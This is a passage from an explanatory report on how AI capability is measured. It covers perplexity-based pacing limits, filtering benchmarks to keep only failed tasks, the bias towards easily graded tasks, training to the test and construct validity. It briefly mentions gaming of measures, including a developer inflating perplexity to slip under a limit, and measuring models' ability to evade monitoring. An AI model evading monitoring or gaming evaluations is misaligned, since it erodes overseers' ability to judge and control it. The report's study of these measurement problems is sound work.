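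Developers could also manipulate log-perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a hundred contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a billion, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.2. That is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, although the model would be nearly as useful as before. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but a developer could spread the same effect over many rare words.

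Companies that share a limit would also need comparable numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the trends can be compared, not the values. An outside body could measure each model's loss on the same private collection of text and divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. This would remove the differences between datasets and tokenizers, though developers would still have to give that body access to their models before the later stages of training.

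Nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, either. It can't reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a name that a programmer made up. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.70, the unreleased model would have almost reached it, but if it were 0.40, the model would still be far away. A small further decrease could also mean a large gain in ability or hardly any, so Lewis's objection about equal steps applies to perplexity too.

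Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but "less good than other pacing proposals", and that it could be one part of a better system. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

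## Does replacing solved tests with harder ones measure general capability?

A joint scale still needs harder tests as models improve. Designers usually write a test on which current models score close to zero, then write another once models have solved it. The series shows that models can do increasingly hard tasks. It may not track general capability, meaning the ability to do intellectual work of all kinds, because designers pick tasks that are easy to grade and that current models fail, and developers then train their models on similar tasks.

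### Starting near zero

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, is the best-known advocate of low starting scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) summarises his advice that frontier models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark appears, and that a benchmark is already dead if the best model starts at 80%. Press also suggests aiming for a starting score of −200%, by which he means tasks so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero.

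A benchmark with low initial scores leaves room for improvement and gives developers something to work on. Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compared good benchmarks to unit tests, small automatic checks that programmers sometimes write before the code itself. The test fails at first, so the programmer knows what to build. His example of a good benchmark was SWE-bench, where the best system then solved 12.5% of tasks and the second best 3.8%.

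A benchmark that makes a good target can still measure progress poorly in its first year. A test that met the −200% standard might show no progress for several generations of models. Readers also can't infer much about how capable models are from a starting score near zero. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on ProgramBench but 56% on MirrorCode, a similar test.

### Keeping only the failures

A benchmark designer can easily get a low starting score by running a current model on a large set of candidate tasks and keeping the ones it fails. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. It solves about 300, and the designer keeps the other 700, so the model's starting score on the finished benchmark is zero. If the same model tries again, it solves about 210 of the 700. Its score rises from zero to 30%, which looks like rapid progress on a chart even though the model hasn't changed.

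The size of the effect depends on how many of the failures were due to bad luck. In each row of this table, the model solves about 300 of the 1,000 candidates on its first try.

| Candidate tasks | Kept after one failure | Solved on the second try | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a 30% chance each | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| 500 with a 60% chance, 500 impossible for the model | 700 | 120 | 17% |
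| 300 certain, 700 impossible for the model | 700 | 0 | 0% |

Real benchmarks probably fall between the first row and the last. The blogger shash42 gives a similar example in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* If one model solves 70% of the candidate tests and the designer keeps only the rest, that model starts at 0% on the new benchmark. A second model of equal ability would score 70% if the two models' errors were unrelated. shash42 acknowledges that errors usually are related, so the jump would be smaller, but even a modest effect makes scores rise faster than ability.

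Designers can easily correct the starting score by running the models again on the chosen tasks and publishing only the new results. The benchmark in the first row of the table would then start at 30%. Designers can also require several failures before they keep a task. If they required four, the second row's benchmark would contain about 13 solvable tasks and 500 impossible ones, and the model would score only 1.5% on a fifth attempt. Requiring more failures doesn't help in the first row, where the 240 remaining tasks are no harder than the ones removed.

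Even with fresh attempts, the remaining tasks aren't representative. The filter removes tasks the chosen model is good at, which favours competitors with different strengths. It also concentrates faulty tasks, since no model can solve those legitimately. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates are faulty, a model that solves 30% of the sound tasks leaves 665 of them, so 7% of the finished benchmark is faulty. A model that solves 90% leaves only 95 sound tasks, and the faulty share rises to 34%. The better the filtering model, the more carefully people have to check the remaining tasks. OpenAI found many faulty tasks among o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified, which fits this pattern.

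In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that collecting examples that fool a current model doesn't address the causes of bad benchmarks. They wanted larger, better-designed datasets with more reliable answers. shash42 advises designers to find out how the tasks they keep differ from those they remove, because later gains will probably reflect progress on whatever distinguishes the remaining tasks. For example, if the remaining questions are hard because they concern obscure facts, rising scores will show that models know more obscure facts.

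### Tasks that are easy to grade

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists four features of the familiar reasoning benchmark: the tasks use only text, the answers are easy to grade, the work takes an expert no more than a few hours, and experts do it better than AI. It calls this combination obsolete and recommends giving up at least one feature. The easy-grading requirement is the most serious limit on what such benchmarks can show about general capability, because it excludes so much ordinary work. One example from METR (2025) is the documentation programmers write to explain their code. It is hard to test automatically whether an explanation is good.

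In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are especially concerned with forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most evaluations of that ability use tasks with easily checked results, and models have improved rapidly on them. But when agents wrote research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. If the gap is growing, a series of verifiable tests will increasingly overstate progress towards automated research.

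Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for such a gap. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's explanation that it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each solution, but is harder to apply where success is less well defined. The tasks easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on.

The writer Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and offers several trends as evidence:

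- LMCA, made by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models score each argument, and the makers compare the scores with those given by experts. At the pace since 2023, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028.
- On a benchmark of research taste, a model designs experiments to improve another model, and better designs reach the same result with less computing. Progress on it sped up around the start of 2026.
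- Harvey LAB tests realistic legal work. GPT-5.4 completed none of its tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

These examples are good evidence that AI is improving outside coding and mathematics, but weaker evidence of how fast. Todd links his two Harvey LAB figures to different leaderboard pages, one marked as version 1, so the tasks may have changed between March and November. LMCA, like TASTE, rewards agreement with experts, and a model can learn to predict experts' opinions without being able to produce a good argument. The experiments in the research-taste benchmark have a measurable outcome, so they are easier to verify than the choice of a research question.

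Kapoor and colleagues could also be right about the gap even if Todd is right about the trends. Suppose models can do one-hour tasks today, both verifiable and open-ended. If the length doubles every 3.6 months for verifiable tasks, as METR estimates, and every 7.2 months for open-ended ones, then after a year models can do ten-hour verifiable tasks and three-hour open-ended ones. Both abilities would have improved quickly, but the gap would have widened. On Todd's view, the lag would instead stay at about two years or shrink.

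Repeated tests could settle which view is correct if the tasks and the judges' standards stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with better models and scaffolds. Epoch AI suggests entering AI work in competitions where people already judge each other's work, such as short-story contests or best-paper awards at conferences. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. A single prize would be a noisy measure, but it would cover work that automatic graders can't assess.

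### Training for the test

Developers try to raise their models' benchmark scores, so a popular benchmark also changes what models learn. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that when many teams try to raise the same score, they keep the techniques that happen to suit that test. Over time, this has much the same effect as leaking the answers, even if no model ever sees them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people target it. The survey adds that a suspicious pattern of scores is not enough to show that this has happened, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

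A benchmark with a shortcut is especially likely to overestimate general capability. shash42 reports that a solver can answer at least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, without seeing the images. Designers of multiple-choice tests often make up the wrong options, so the right one may stand out. Even if current models don't use a shortcut, later models may learn to use it during training.

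The same problem can affect an open-ended benchmark. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours, one graphics processor and web access to improve a small language model at a set task. Epoch AI recommends such optimisation problems because they have no fixed maximum and remain useful after AI has passed the human baseline. But shash42 found that the two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, usually trained the small model on worked solutions written by a stronger model. This is sensible under the rules, but a developer building the world's strongest model has no stronger one to copy. An agent could therefore score higher by getting better at finding solutions to copy, without AI being any closer to improving itself.

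Deveci and Ataman compared benchmark scores within seven types of reasoning, such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. A model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type, though by different amounts. They also found that scores often fell when a harder benchmark of the same type appeared, and concluded that many gains were specific to particular benchmarks.

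A harder test should produce lower scores even if the ability is perfectly general, and a test made of questions that models have failed should produce much lower ones, so the drop doesn't show that the ability isn't general. Writing new questions of the same difficulty is more informative. Researchers have done this for the school mathematics test GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues report that models' scores dropped significantly on the new questions. So some of the success on the original test came from exposure to it, although that comparison predates today's models.

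More recent evidence suggests that gains spread at least to similar tasks. The extra training behind Cognition's SWE-2 helped about equally on FrontierCode's old and new tasks. Both versions test the same kind of work, however, so this result doesn't show whether a model that improves at coding also improves at legal work or planning. A controlled experiment would give one of two copies of a model extra training on benchmark-like tasks, then compare the copies on work that resembles those tasks less and less.

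Developers may also make models more general even if training in one field does little to improve performance in others. If they train a model on law, finance, biology and a hundred other kinds of work, it can become useful for most jobs even though each gain is narrow. A customer might not care whether gains carry over between fields. It matters more for forecasts, because a model that needs new training for every field will advance slowly wherever developers can't build good training tasks.

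### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues assessed how well designers establish it. They searched papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Their main findings were:

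| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Experts disagree about almost half of the definitions. The review also found that more than a quarter of designers relied at least partly on whatever questions were easiest to obtain, which can bias a test in unexpected ways. For example, examination boards choose convenient numbers for exams without calculators, so a benchmark that reuses those questions won't show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

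These figures show weak documentation more clearly than invalid tests, because a benchmark can be good even if its designer offers no evidence of validity. Two reviewers assessed the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out everything since 2024 and benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so it describes academic benchmarks better than the tests developers now put in their announcements.

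Raji and colleagues made this criticism in 2021, when they objected to vaguely defined benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the point that designers often don't specify the concept they want to measure. It then tests whether benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" correspond to separate abilities. If they do, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

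Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. Among the remaining capability tests, model rankings agreed about as well between tests of different concepts as between tests of the same concept, except for summarisation. They also tried to predict individual answers, first with one shared ability for each pair of benchmarks and then with two separate ones. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, the second ability added only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge test, and 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests.

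A test's format often affected how it ranked models more than its subject did. When Desai and colleagues analysed capability and safety tests together, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. One widely reported test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it is careless about what it can infer.

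This agreement between tests is a problem for measuring reasoning in particular, but it is partly good news for measuring general capability, because it suggests that many tests with different names measure something in common. The agreement is probably weaker among the best models. The study's open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model will outscore a very small one on almost any test. Desai and colleagues also limited the study to tasks with a single response, so their results don't show that an agent's work over many hours depends on the same ability.

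### Expert judgment as the scarce input

Better construct validity takes expert time, which may become harder to supply as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the problem as a simple model. The power of a question to separate frontier models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of frontier models. φ is highest when the two are equal and falls when the question is much too easy or much too hard. The last term, z, measures how far contamination or targeted training has exposed the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a question with z = 0.5 has lost half its power.

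As c rises, only the hardest questions on a fixed test still separate the best models. Replacing the others requires people who can write harder questions and know the right answers. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on this work, because everyone benefits from a valid benchmark but its maker earns only part of that value.

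Esposito and Zhang assume the rising cost in their model, so the model can't prove it. They support the assumption with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, an expert-labour platform that benefits if customers believe good experts are scarce. A rising cost is still plausible. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took its maintainers more than 6,000 hours in total, which would cost over $600,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, whereas MMLU's questions came from free websites.

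That sum is still small for a company that trains frontier models, and benchmark designers have replaced some of the expert work. ProgramBench and the collections of open mathematics problems, for example, need no expert to write an answer key. OpenAI says models now make it practical to inspect a benchmark's instructions, tests and solutions in far more depth, but it also wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch.

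These substitutes work best for tasks that a computer can grade. When a model designs an evaluation or writes a legal argument, an expert has to read the result, and this has to be repeated for every new model. If too few experts are available, benchmarks may concentrate even more on work that a computer can grade, which is the bias that worries Kapoor and colleagues.

### What a solved test still shows

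Despite these criticisms, a solved task is still evidence of what a model can do, as long as the grading was sound and the model didn't copy the answer. A model that has rebuilt a 16,000-line program can do that job, even if the designer chose the program because earlier models couldn't. Epoch AI makes a similar point about open mathematics problems, each of which is a valuable case study even when the results don't form a neat percentage. But biased selection makes it hard to infer how many other tasks the model can do.

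Scores that rise together are stronger evidence of general capability when the tests' designers chose tasks for different reasons. Epoch AI's joint index and the rankings in Desai and colleagues' study both point to a large component shared across tests. An artefact of one company's training or one designer's filter should affect some tests much more than others. Separate artefacts are unlikely to explain the gains on freelance projects, unseen games and formal proofs, because these tests have different makers and graders. However, a common bias towards verifiable work could still affect many of them at once.

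METR (2026) takes a similar middle position after finding that maintainers would reject many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. It advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence "rather than as decisive", but does not say that people should stop using them to compare models.

Critics who infer lasting limits from a low starting score have a poor record. In May 2024, Konwinski listed tool use and complex logical inference among the skills AI had yet to master at a human level. He was describing the present and expected such benchmarks to speed up progress. As a forecast, the list would have been badly wrong, since a little over two years later the best models passed nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, even allowing for that benchmark's easier tasks and contamination. ARC Prize also wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than AI at its games.

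That record is a reason to doubt that any new benchmark will stay out of reach for long. It is less useful for predicting progress on open-ended work, because the limits that models passed were mostly on tasks with a clear test of success.
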